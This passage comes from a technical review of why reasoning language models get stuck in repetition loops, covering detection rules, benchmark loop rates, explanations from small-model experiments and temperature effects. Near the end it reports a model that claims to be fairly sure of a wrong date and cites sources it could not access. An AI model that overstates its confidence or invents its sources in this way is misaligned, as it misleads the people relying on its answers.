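| 10-gram, 10 times | 84 | 49 | 89 | 64 |

The loosest rule flags half of QwQ-32B's responses. When the researchers read responses that it flagged but the main rule didn't, nearly all were false positives, such as a model reusing the expression (33/(2√14))y throughout a calculation. A loop rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the rule is reported with it.

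### Rules for numbered lists and reworded arguments

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a detector for a kind of loop that the 30-gram rule would miss. They asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. When the smallest model listed the 88 constellations, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, and entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans". The entry numbers kept increasing, so the text never repeated exactly.

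Their detector reports a "tight loop" if the output ends with a unit of 5 to 40 tokens repeated at least three times, and a "soft loop" if at least four consecutive lines are identical, ignoring list markers, capitalization and extra spaces. The researchers compared the detector with human judgements of 81 outputs. About 88% of the outputs it flagged were real loops (its precision), and it found about 82% of the real loops (its recall). It is not designed to catch what they call "doom looping", in which a model spends thousands of tokens rephrasing its doubts about one fact.

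To find less regular repetition, the tester needs a written definition and a reader to apply it. *Right On Q* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives a good definition, in which a response is looping if one unit recurs verbatim, or with trivial changes such as a counter, at least about eight times in a row or for about 1,000 characters. This includes a list that counts upward forever or keeps testing values long after the answer is settled, but not a table of distinct cases that comes to an end. The definition also excludes an argument that the model redoes in different words, "however unproductive", so a tester who wants to count statement loops in their reworded stage needs a separate label for them.

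The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 use this definition to label every wrong answer twice, without being told which model had written it. The two labels matched for 93.6% of responses to MATH-500 problems and 95.9% of responses to AIME problems, and the researchers read the disputed and doubtful cases themselves. The agreement shows that the definition is clear enough to apply consistently, but the labels could still be wrong, because the same model could make the same mistake twice.

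Zheng and colleagues also measure how much of a trace is repetition. They count a token as repeated if it falls in the third or later copy of an identical 32-token span. With 4-token spans, the third "So the sum is 18" in the invented trace would count, so one-third of the trace would be repetition. This measure distinguishes a model that loops for its last 500 tokens from one that loops for 25,000, which a yes-or-no flag can't do.

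Keyword counts take less computation but are much less specific. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) defines a "Cyclic Reasoning Ratio" as the share of sentences that contain a word or phrase from a fixed list of "cyclic" keywords. The paper presents the ratio only as a proxy for inefficiency. A model that rechecks a sum and finds a mistake can score the same as one that rechecks it endlessly, and a loop of plain statements can score zero because it contains none of the keywords.

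*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) defines a loop as a model repeatedly resuming from a partial solution that it has already found to be wrong. This structural definition covers reworded repetition and excludes harmless repetition in tables, but applying it requires working out which partial solutions the model has rejected.

### Loop rates on AIME problems

Pipis and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 1,200 responses per model at each temperature. They did not use a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens already in the text. A later correction to the paper's experiments with small models trained from scratch does not change these measurements.

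All nine models looped at low temperature. Among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the loop rate at temperature 0 was 76% with 1.5 billion parameters, 49% with 7 billion and 37% with 32 billion. OpenThinker3-7B looped in 10% of responses, compared with 30% for its smaller version and 4% for their teacher. Looping fell as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, smaller models also looped more than larger ones, and students more than their teachers.

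The figures at temperature 0 are less precise than 1,200 responses would suggest. Greedy decoding gives nearly the same trace each time, so the 20 responses to each problem are probably close to copies, and the effective sample size is closer to 60, the number of problems. The gap between 76% and 37% is still too large to be explained by chance, but a gap of a few points could easily be.

Harder problems usually caused more looping. For each model, the researchers took the five problems from each contest that it solved least often at temperature 0.8 and the five it solved most often, which gave 20 hard and 20 easy problems. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% to the easy ones.

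Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models, by contrast, looped more on easy problems. The researchers read the responses and found that the models often solved the problem, presented the answer and then repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they were cut off. The models reached that point more often on easy problems. A tester should therefore record whether a loop began before or after the answer. If the scoring rule accepts answers from unfinished traces, a loop that begins after the answer uses extra tokens but doesn't necessarily lower the score.

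### LoopBench

The AIME doesn't make stronger models loop very often. *Circular Reasoning* introduces a benchmark, LoopBench, that tries to. It has 100 problems of each of seven types:

- **Exact arithmetic:** square roots digit by digit, long division, and roots by Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step.
- **Recursive reasoning:** Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, routes through a grid with obstacles, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce.

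GPT-5 wrote the problems, and most need more than 100 steps. The prompt instructs the model to work through them "without skipping any steps or omitting any intermediate quantities", which rules out many of the shortcuts a sensible solver would take. The loop rates therefore don't estimate how often the same models loop in ordinary use.

The benchmark counts two kinds of loop separately. A numerical loop is a block of digits repeated back to back for more than 500 tokens, so a six-digit block would have to appear 84 times. A statement loop is a sentence, or group of sentences, that recurs more than a set number of times.

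At temperature 0.6, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of the problems, with statement loops on 45% and numerical loops on 17%. The closed models ran at their default settings. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7%, and nearly all of these were numerical loops. Both looped slightly more with thinking off. Neither looped on AIME 2025.

Temperature affected the two kinds of loop differently. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's statement loops from 61% to 4%, but only halved its numerical loops, from 31% to 15%. For Phi-4-reasoning, numerical loops rose from 20% to 39%. At temperature 0.6, models without reasoning training had statement loop rates under 3% and numerical loop rates of 14% to 25%.

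Some of the problems themselves are faulty. The paper prints one representative problem of each type, and at least three of the seven could distort the loop rates:

- The square-root problem asks for √99,980,001 to 700 decimal places, although the benchmark is supposed to stop at 500. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If each digit is a token, the detector would count that answer as a numerical loop.
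- The route problem asks for a path from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9). Each move changes one coordinate by 1, and every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 is blocked, apart from the start and the goal. The sum has to rise from 0 to 36 one step at a time and can't get past 3, so there is no path.
- In the logic puzzle, 16 logicians stand in a grid. Each can see the other numbers in the same row, and all know that every row adds up to 50. Each could find the missing number at once by subtraction, but the puzzle has them all fail to do so for 35 rounds.

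A model that loops on an impossible problem has still failed, because it should say that the problem has no solution. But this is weak evidence about whether it would loop on a solvable problem. Anyone who uses LoopBench should check that each problem has a solution and compare repeated digits with the correct expansion. Scoring the answers would also help, because the loop rates don't distinguish a model that completes the calculation from one that gives up after a few lines.

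### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less within a family. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* reports the same trend in failed attempts at AIME 2025. *Circular Reasoning*, by contrast, finds no significant correlation between looping and either size or distillation. Its own results, sorted by family, are closer to those of Pipis and colleagues than that conclusion suggests. These are the percentages of LoopBench problems at temperature 0.6:

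| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1 | 44.9 | 62.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1 | 37.1 | 56.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0 | 36.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 10.4 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0 | 5.4 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4 | 4.3 | 30.7 |

In both studies, the 32B distilled model looped 12 percentage points less often than the 7B (37% against 49% on the AIME, 50% against 62% here). In the Qwen3 family, the total looping rate hardly changes with size, because statement loops become rarer while numerical loops become more common. The rise in numerical loops also appears at temperatures 0.1 and 1.0. AIME problems seldom call for hundreds of decimal places, so Pipis and colleagues would have seen little numerical looping.

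It is unclear why larger Qwen3 models produce more numerical loops. They may follow the no-skipping instruction more closely and get further into the long expansions, where even correct digits can trigger the detector. Comparing the repeated digits with the true answers would test this.

LoopBench's reasoning models start at 7 billion parameters, so its comparison of model sizes leaves out the 1.5B models that looped most on the AIME. Differences between families are also larger than differences between sizes, which hides the effect of size across a mixed set of models. For example, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a student of a later version of R1, looped on 15% of LoopBench problems, far less than the older 32B student. Its low rate also counts against any simple rule that distilled models loop more, but Pipis and colleagues compared students only with their own teacher.

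The settings also have a large effect. In the study by Pipis and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 49% of AIME responses at temperature 0 with no repetition penalty. In LoopBench, it looped on 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems (17%) at temperature 0.1 with a penalty of 1.1. The detection rules and the exact problems also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to any one setting. With 30 problems, each one that loops adds 3.3 percentage points to the rate, which is too coarse to show an effect of model size.

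Together, the results support the claim that larger models get stuck in repeated statements less often than smaller models in the same family. They don't support the same claim for repeated digits or for comparisons between families.

### Compressed and newer models

Quantizing a model, which means storing its learned numbers with fewer bits to save memory, can greatly change how often it loops. Zheng and colleagues compared full-precision Qwen3 models with quantized versions at temperature 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens. At full precision, Qwen3-1.7B gave no wrong answers that involved looping on the 500 MATH-500 problems. When quantized to 2 bits, it did so on 11% to 54% of them, depending on which of three existing methods they used. Qwen3-4B made one such error on 90 AIME problems at full precision, but made them on 7% to 11% of the problems at 3 bits. A tester who runs a quantized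 copy should therefore report the number of bits and not attribute its loops to the original model.

Loops and cut-off runs need separate counts. In the same study, the researchers retrained a 3-bit Qwen3-4B with their own method. The model then made no looping errors on AIME, but it still hit the token limit in about 8.5% of runs, averaged over three rounds of testing.

Published loop rates for models released since July 2026 are scarce. *Jais 3* (2026), the November report on a family of Arabic-focused models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, gives an average loop rate of 13.8% after the models were trained on example conversations. A short extra round of training to reduce repetition cut the rate to 1.2%. These are the developers' own averages and can't be compared directly with the AIME or LoopBench figures. But they show that ordinary training could still produce frequent loops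 in late 2026, and that a low rate in a released model may reflect a fix made just before release.

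## Why repetition starts and why models rarely escape it

A loop starts when the model returns to something it has already written, and it lasts because each return makes the next one more likely. These two stages seem to have different causes, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

Pipis and colleagues focus on how loops start. Their main clue is that OpenThinker3-1.5B loops far more often than its teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop just as often, so the extra loops must come from errors in what the student learned. The researchers describe two kinds of error that can cause loops, and reproduce both in small models trained on an artificial task for which they know the correct probabilities.

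### Steps that are hard to learn

At many points in a solution, a model can either take the next real step or do something easy, such as restating a fact. The right next step depends on the problem, while a restatement fits almost anywhere.

Suppose the training traces contain the easy action with probability p and the correct next step with probability 1 − p. There are n possible next steps, each correct equally often, and the student can't tell which one the current problem needs. Proposition 3.1 in the paper gives the probabilities that this student learns:

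- the easy action: p
- each of the n next steps: (1 − p) / n

The proof follows from how training scores the student. Let q₀ be the student's probability for the easy action and q₁ to qₙ its probabilities for the next steps. Training minimises the average loss

−p · log q₀ − ((1 − p) / n) · (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

The loss is lowest when each action's probability equals its overall share of the training data. The easy action has a share of p in every context. Each next step is correct in only one of the n contexts, so its share is (1 − p)/n.

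With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the student gives the easy action a probability of 0.30 and each of the five next steps 0.7/5 = 0.14. The total probability of moving forward is still 70%, as in the training traces, but greedy decoding picks the single most probable action, which is the easy one. If that action leads back to the same point, as a restatement does, the student repeats it. Three indistinguishable next steps would be enough to cause this, because each would get only 0.7/3 ≈ 0.23.

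Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. The proposition covers the extreme case, in which the student has no information about which step is right. A real model usually has some, but it still spreads its probability too thinly whenever it can't distinguish the right step from several plausible ones.

### The star-graph experiment

A star graph has a central node, the root, with several branches that each end in a leaf. Pipis and colleagues added a start node that leads to the root. The prompt lists all the connections, with the node numbers shuffled, and names the start node and the goal, which is one of the leaves. The model must write a walk from the start to the goal, one node at a time.

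At every node, the training walks move one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. The jump is easy to learn because the model only has to copy the start node from the prompt. Most forward steps are also easy because each node on a branch has only one successor. The forward step from the root is harder, because the model has to work out which of the five branches leads to the goal. Earlier research found that Transformers trained in this way fail to learn which branch to choose. They give each branch about the same probability, so here each branch gets about 0.14, while the jump gets 0.30.

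A Transformer with 85 million parameters was trained on 2 million such walks and tested on new graphs. On graphs with five branches of four steps each, greedy decoding often alternated between the start and the root. Only 5.48% of walks reached the goal, although choosing a branch at random would succeed 20% of the time. Raising the temperature shortened the loops but raised accuracy only to about 20%. The training walks never entered a wrong branch, so the model had no examples of leaving one to try another.

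In a second version, the training walks included some exploration. At the root, they took the correct branch with probability 0.5, one of the others with probability 0.2, and the jump with probability 0.3. At temperature 1, the model trained on these walks reached the goal 72% of the time, while a perfect learner would almost always reach it. The model's responses averaged 67.4 tokens, 2.74 times the perfect learner's 24.6.

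Two variations show that the difficulty of the step matters. When the branches were only two steps long, the model learned to pick the right one and looping almost disappeared. The researchers then trained smaller networks on these short branches, with a larger set of node numbers. Under greedy decoding, the full 12-layer model never went back from the root to the start, while a 2-layer model did so about 10 times per walk and a 1-layer model about 53 times. A step can therefore be hard either because training fails to find the solution or because the network is too small. The 1-layer model also gave the jump an average probability of about 0.53, well above the 0.3 in its training data. The proposition doesn't predict this increase, which makes loops even more likely.

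These numbers come from a corrected version of the paper. The earlier version has different figures because a padding error affected its training runs.

This account may also explain why training a model to reason can make it loop more. A loop requires an easy action that leads back to the same place, and reasoning traces are full of such actions, including restatements and fresh starts. Microsoft's ordinary Phi-4 model loops very little. Under greedy decoding, Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its AIME responses, and a version with additional reinforcement learning looped in 45%.

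### Errors that persist over time

The second cause can lead to repetition even when no step is hard. In another set of training walks, Pipis and colleagues chose one of the five branches at random, followed it to its leaf, and returned to the start to choose again if the leaf was wrong. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2, and the trained model's probabilities were off by only around 0.05.

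When the researchers sampled from this model, errors of that size hardly mattered. About 99% of walks reached the goal, and at temperature 1 they were as long as a perfect learner's. Under greedy decoding, only 44% reached the goal. The most-visited branch in each walk averaged almost 12 visits, although one visit is enough to find out that it is wrong.

Under greedy decoding, the model takes the leading branch even when its lead is tiny. The same branch led on consecutive visits 80% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance, so the model usually repeated its choice. The second-ranked branch also stayed the same 60% of the time. Greedy decoding never selects the second-ranked branch, so its persistence can't come from the model copying its own earlier choice. The researchers conclude that Transformers tend to repeat the same errors when they return to a similar decision.

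The training data also contribute to looping. The walks choose branches at random, regardless of which have already failed, so even a model that copied them perfectly would not favor untried branches under greedy decoding. The researchers therefore lowered a branch's probability by 0.1 once a walk had visited it and shared the difference among the untried branches. After one failure, the failed branch has a probability of 0.1 and each of the other four has 0.225. A model trained on the modified walks never revisited a branch under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. This suggests that distillation would cause fewer loops if the teacher's traces switched to a new approach after a failure, although the star graph experiment doesn't test how well that would work for mathematics.

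The two causes can also combine. In a version with ten branches, the training walks took the correct branch half the time and four of the wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. At first the student can't tell the branches apart. After following a wrong one and returning, it can recognise that branch and assigns it its training probability of 0.125. The other nine, still indistinguishable, split the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so the branch that has just failed is now the most likely choice. The researchers suggest this is why walks under greedy decoding visited their most-visited branch 17 times on average. Only 15% of those walks reached the goal, compared with 80% at temperature 1.

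### The same patterns in real traces

Pipis and colleagues looked for these patterns in two AIME traces by OpenThinker3-1.5B. One problem divides the letters A to L at random into six pairs and writes each pair in alphabetical order as a two-letter word. The task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then repeatedly explained that a word consists of its two letters in alphabetical order. Its wording varied at first, but later became nearly identical from sentence to sentence and stayed that way to the end. It never reached the necessary insight that no pair can consist of two letters from H to L.

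The researchers cut this trace just before the final loop and had both the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue it. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7, and GPT-5 found key insights in 34 of the teacher's but only 1 of the student's. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 and 8. This fits the first cause, since the student assigns very little probability to the steps that would advance the solution.

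In the other trace, on divisibility by 22, the model kept making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction. This looks more like the second cause, because the model moves forward each time but re-enters the same wrong branch. Starting from the first contradiction, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations corrected the mistake and solved the problem. The student's repeated the mistake two or three more times before correcting it, then got stuck later. At temperature 0.7, 19 of the student's 50 sampled continuations got past the contradiction, compared with all 50 of the teacher's. That gap is far larger than the small errors in the five-branch experiment, so the ten-branch version, which combines both causes, matches this trace more closely.

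The same run ended by repeating a line about triples of digits that sum to 17. By then the model had found all three (3, 6, 8; 4, 5, 8; and 4, 6, 7) and only had to count them. Doing so would have ended the loop, but the solution would still have been wrong, because with a last digit of 2 the triples should sum to 16. All five of the teacher's greedy continuations from this point also looped.

The teacher had easily escaped from the earlier cut, so thousands of tokens of confused text may have made it more likely to loop. But the later cut also came after the repeated line had appeared, and that line alone could explain the result. A tester who gives a stalled trace to a stronger model should therefore cut the trace at several points, including one well before the visible loop.

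### From circling to verbatim repetition

The letter-pair trace kept returning to the same ideas before it repeated itself word for word. *Circular Reasoning* reports the same order in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers averaged the network's internal activity over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters, so that sentences with similar content tended to share a cluster. In looping traces, the sentences began to cycle through the same few clusters while their wording still varied. Many of these sentences expressed doubt or announced a fresh start, such as "Wait, let me think differently."

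They also compared 50 looping samples with 50 that didn't loop. Words such as "But" and "Wait", which often open a sentence that changes direction, were most common just before verbatim repetition began. They also received the largest share of attention there. (Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the computation of the next one.)

The paper concludes that these words cause statement loops by taking up attention that the model needs for the rest of the problem. The comparison doesn't establish this, because a model that has run out of ideas will probably write "But" and "Wait" often, and may loop for that same reason, whatever words it uses. A detector of warning signs in the network's internal activity raised an alarm before 64% to 76% of statement loops, depending on the model, but also on 24% to 34% of traces that never looped.

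Unlike statement loops, numerical loops arise mainly in calculations whose correct output is long and repetitive, such as a decimal expansion with a recurring block. The digits fill the recent text, and the model keeps writing them after it should have stopped. It would have to count the digits to stop at the right place, but in a long run of zeros the nearby text looks almost the same after 300 digits as after 500. This would explain why numerical loops are also common in models without reasoning training, which rarely produce statement loops.

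### Why loops keep going

Each repetition raises the probability of the next. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this with a 750-million-parameter model. They took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random words, repeated each one 100 times in the model's input, and recorded the probability the model gave to each word in each copy.

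After a single repetition, the probability had already risen for more than 90% of the words. It kept rising with further copies until it levelled off, even for the random strings. The probability of ordinary sentences started higher, rose faster and reached a higher level. Greedy decoding produces high-probability text, so it tends to write the sentences most likely to turn into loops.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) extended the measurements to eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and up to 200 copies. A loop continues for another copy only if the model picks the expected token at every position, so the probability of a complete copy is the product of its token probabilities. The probability of several more copies is the product of the probabilities of each copy.

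Suppose the repeated line has 20 tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the model has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of completing the next copy and a 13% chance of completing ten in a row. If the probability of each token rises to 0.9999, the model has an 82% chance of completing another 100 copies. A small increase in token probability can therefore turn a few repeats into a loop that uses up the token budget.

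Some common sampling settings can make a loop impossible to leave. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9 and discards the rest. If the loop's next token has a probability of at least 0.9, it is the only token kept. If this happens at every position, the loop continues until the token budget runs out. In Chen and Wang's tests, half of the sentences had reached 0.9 at every position after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model. The researchers had pasted in the copies for most of these sentences, so the numbers may differ for loops that a model writes itself.

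Components called induction heads seem to be part of the reason for the rising confidence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes them as pairs of attention heads, the units that carry out the attention calculation. The first head adds information about the preceding token to each token. The second finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", the heads make "sat" more likely. This helps a model pick up patterns from its prompt and also makes the heads good at copying whole passages.

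Induction heads explain why loops continue better than why they start. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared loops that arose after ordinary text with loops induced by giving a model two copies of a passage. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of research models, two heads contributed to both kinds of loop. After ordinary text, these heads became strongly active only when the passage had appeared about twice. Small contributions from many other heads also pushed the model towards repetition. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly describes a fallback mechanism in which attention collapses onto uninformative tokens, such as line breaks, without relying on dedicated copying circuits. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that in Gemma-2B, the neurons most involved in repetition appear in much the same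 layers as induction heads, but that the pattern differs across architectures.

In the reasoning-model traces that *Circular Reasoning* examined, attention was concentrated on the first few tokens and the most recent ones, a pattern the paper calls "V-shaped". When the recent text consists of copies, the network draws mostly on the loop itself. As the loop went on, the share of attention on repeated tokens increased, and the internal activity for the same token in successive copies became almost identical. Because the network is then in nearly the same state as it was one copy earlier, it produces nearly the same output.

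Models probably learn the build-up of confidence. In both OpenThinker traces, the probability of the most likely token climbed towards 1 once the final loop had begun. But in the first star-graph task with exploration, the probability of jumping back to the start stayed roughly constant however often the model had looped. It climbed towards 1 only when Pipis and colleagues replaced 0.1% of the training walks with walks that only looped. They suggest that the highly repetitive text found in real training data may be enough to teach a model that repetition tends to continue.

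### How far this applies to larger models

The star-graph experiments show that learning errors can cause loops. They can't show what share of loops these errors cause in a real model, because their largest network has 85 million parameters and their task has one difficult decision. Both real traces come from the same small student model, and the attention measurements come from models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

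Two studies provide further evidence by removing parts of larger models. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) removed three quarters of the specialised subnetworks, called experts, from a reasoning model with 122 billion parameters. This raised the share of problems that ended in a verbatim loop at the token limit by 36.7 percentage points, with an interval of 28 to 46. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) pruned models with 7 and 14 billion parameters that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, then had them continue reasoning traces that already contained enough information to identify the right answer. With 70% of the weights removed, the chance of going from progress to cyclic reasoning was about 8%, compared with at most 3% for the intact models. The pruned models were also more likely to continue cyclic reasoning once it had begun.

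Pruning makes a network less accurate without adding repetitive text to its training data. Pruned models loop more, as the learning-error account predicts, and the first study shows that the effect isn't limited to small models. But removing parts of a trained network only crudely imitates the errors that arise in ordinary training, so we can't use these results to estimate how often an intact frontier model would loop.

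*Circular Reasoning* found no clear link between looping and model size, and attributes looping to the way models generate text rather than to limited capacity. The two explanations are partly compatible. Capacity and training could determine how often a model starts to loop, while attention to recent text keeps the loop going in models of any size.

Outsiders can sometimes see closed commercial models loop, but they can rarely see the probabilities or attention behind the loops. In the Google developer forum post *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a development team reported that 3% to 5% of its requests ended in reasoning loops when it sent more than 100 at once. The loops used up output limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The report covers only one team's experience with a preview version, and a fault in the serving software under heavy load could have contributed.

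### What temperature can and can't fix

Developers recommend a fairly high temperature partly to prevent loops. Qwen tells users of Qwen3's thinking mode to set the temperature to 0.6 and never to use greedy decoding, which can cause "endless repetitions". Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning.

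The numbers from Proposition 3.1 show what temperature does for a student that can't tell five branches apart. At temperature 1, the easy jump has a probability of 0.30 and each branch has 0.14. Applying the temperature formula from the start of this report to those values gives:

| Temperature | Easy jump | The correct branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
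| 1 | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 breaks the loop, because the student then leaves the root 70% of the time. But it takes a wrong branch in four out of five exits, because it gives the correct branch the same score as each of the four wrong ones. For the same reason, no temperature can raise the correct branch's probability above one in six, although the training walks took that branch 70% of the time.

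The star-graph results follow this pattern. When the learning errors were small, sampling at temperature 1 fixed the problem almost completely. When the model hadn't learned the decisive step, sampling got it out of most loops, but it still wandered, and its responses were 2.74 times as long as necessary. Similarly, the OpenThinker students seldom loop on AIME problems at high temperatures, but they still write longer responses than their teacher. The absence of loops at temperature 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model is making progress.

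Raising the temperature also works less well once a loop is established. Chen and Wang had two models each write structured text, such as tables and lists, 360 times with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the developers' recommended settings, including a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-4B looped until it hit the limit in 59 runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 54. Turning off top-p and similar cut-offs made every loop escapable in principle, but the counts fell only to 53 and 40. At temperature 1 they fell to 24 and 0. As the LoopBench results showed, a higher temperature is also less effective against numerical loops than against statement loops.

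Raising the temperature makes the model more likely to abandon a pointless restatement, but also more likely to miscopy a digit, because temperature applies to every token. In the star-graph task, accuracy fell slightly at very high temperatures because the model sometimes wrote moves that didn't exist in the graph. Long calculations contain many more steps where such an error can occur.

Testers can't always control temperature. According to a blog post by Schmalbach about Google's migration guide, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept a temperature value in a request but ignore it. Comparing these models' loop rates at different temperature values would then show no effect, even if temperature does influence looping.

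## Tracking answers: one wrong answer repeated, or several in alternation

Raising the temperature can stop a model from repeating itself word for word, but the model may still switch among the same few wrong answers. An n-gram count may not show this, so the tester can instead list the answers in a trace in order and look at how they recur.

### Extracting the sequence

1. Mark each place where the trace commits to a final answer, and skip intermediate results. Lee and colleagues search for boxed expressions, the phrase "the answer is" and similar wordings.
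2. Put equal answers in the same form. In the problem on divisibility by 22, a trace may give 2,304 or 279, and both belong to the same solution because the contest subtracts 2,025.
3. Next to each answer, note its position, whether a calculation leads to it, and whether the text later rejects it and why.
4. Count the distinct answers, the switches and the returns. A switch is an answer that differs from the one just before it. A return is a switch to an answer that appeared earlier. Count returns to rejected answers separately.

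Every switch leads either to a new answer or back to an old one, and every distinct answer after the first arrives by a switch. This gives a quick check on the counts:

returns = switches − (distinct answers − 1)

| Sequence | Answers | Distinct | Switches | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A B A B A | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| A B C D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

A text search misses answers that the model phrases unusually. The tester can also cut the trace at regular points and force an answer at each one, as described earlier for cut-off runs. This produces a sequence of answers even when the model states none on its own, but some will be guesses that it would never have written down, so these sequences shouldn't be averaged with those from a text search.

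### What the three sequences suggest

**A A A A** means the model has settled on an answer. If the answer is wrong, each recount probably repeats the same mistake, as in the invented trace where the model multiplied the same numbers twice and got 4,608 both times. Four matching answers are then no better evidence than one. Agreement is stronger evidence when the derivations differ.

A model can also reach the correct answer and repeat it instead of stopping. In one of the two AIME traces that Lee and colleagues print, Nemotron-4B attempted the problem on divisibility by 22. It reached the correct answer, 279, questioned it, reached it again, decided to think about the problem differently, wrote that the answer might be 279, and ran out of tokens. Lee and colleagues describe this as drifting away from the correct answer, but the extracts they print contain no other answer.

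An answer sequence of A B A B A suggests that the model has two answers and no way to choose between them. If the same two objections cause each switch, the next switch is predictable and more tokens probably won't help. A single return to an earlier answer (A B A) is much weaker evidence that the model is stuck, because a model that wrongly rejects a correct answer has to return to it to get the problem right.

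**A B C D** is the hardest to interpret. The answers could be four guesses or a series of real corrections, such as halving 4,608 because half of the numbers counted end in an odd digit. The tester has to check whether the model identifies a specific error before each switch and whether the next answer fixes it. If so, a larger budget may well help.

These counts all tend to grow with trace length, so comparing models requires traces of similar length or a rate per thousand tokens.

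### Oscillation in QwQ's traces

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LongReasonArena*, measured how often a model oscillates when it succeeds and when it fails. Their benchmark gives the model a programming exercise from the practice site LeetCode and a specific input. The model has to work out the output step by step in text, and is told not to reply with code alone. The researchers run a known solution to get the correct output, and measure difficulty by the number of lines of code executed. Level 1, the easiest, needs between 100 and 10,000 lines.

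QwQ solved 56.2% of the Level 1 tasks, and its failed traces were much longer than its successful ones. To see what filled them, the researchers used GPT-5 to count the oscillations in each trace and separate harmful ones from genuine self-correction. An oscillation was harmful if the model moved from one wrong answer to another, returned to a result it had already rejected, or repeated similar checks without getting further. It was genuine self-correction if the model found a specific mistake and then worked towards a corrected solution. Failed traces contained 1.03 harmful oscillations on average, compared with 0.2 in successful ones.

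If GPT-5 read one trace for each of the 696 Level 1 tasks, about four-fifths of the harmful oscillations were in failed traces. That is a large difference, but there are two reasons to discount it. Longer traces have more room for oscillation of any kind, and Ding and colleagues don't give a rate per token. The labels also depend partly on the outcome, because a judge that sees a trace end in a wrong answer is more likely to call its switches harmful, and "works towards a corrected solution" is easier to apply when the solution turns out to be correct. Showing the judge each switch without the text that follows it would be fairer.

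The average also limits how many of the failures oscillation can explain. Unless nearly every failed trace had exactly one harmful oscillation, some had several and many had none, and the traces with none must have failed for other reasons.

The same counting works for partial results when a trace has few complete answers. Ding and colleagues also asked QwQ to find words in a grid of letters. On average it found only 4.9 distinct partial paths per trace, and in the trace they print, it keeps returning to paths that had already failed.

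### Repeated wrong answers to factual questions

A model can sometimes find an error in a calculation by redoing it, but it can't work out an obscure date it never learned. In Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, 14 reasoning models answered factual questions without search, at several levels of reasoning effort. For most of them, longer reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy.

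The researchers took questions that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, got wrong and located its final answer in the reasoning traces. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts, the figure fell from 68.2% to 26.3%. The wrong answer also recurred more often at high effort.

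In one example, a model was asked when a researcher had received an honour. At low effort it declined to answer. At high effort it first wrote "maybe in 2005", then mentioned a CV and a list on a website, neither of which it could open. It later wrote that it was fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

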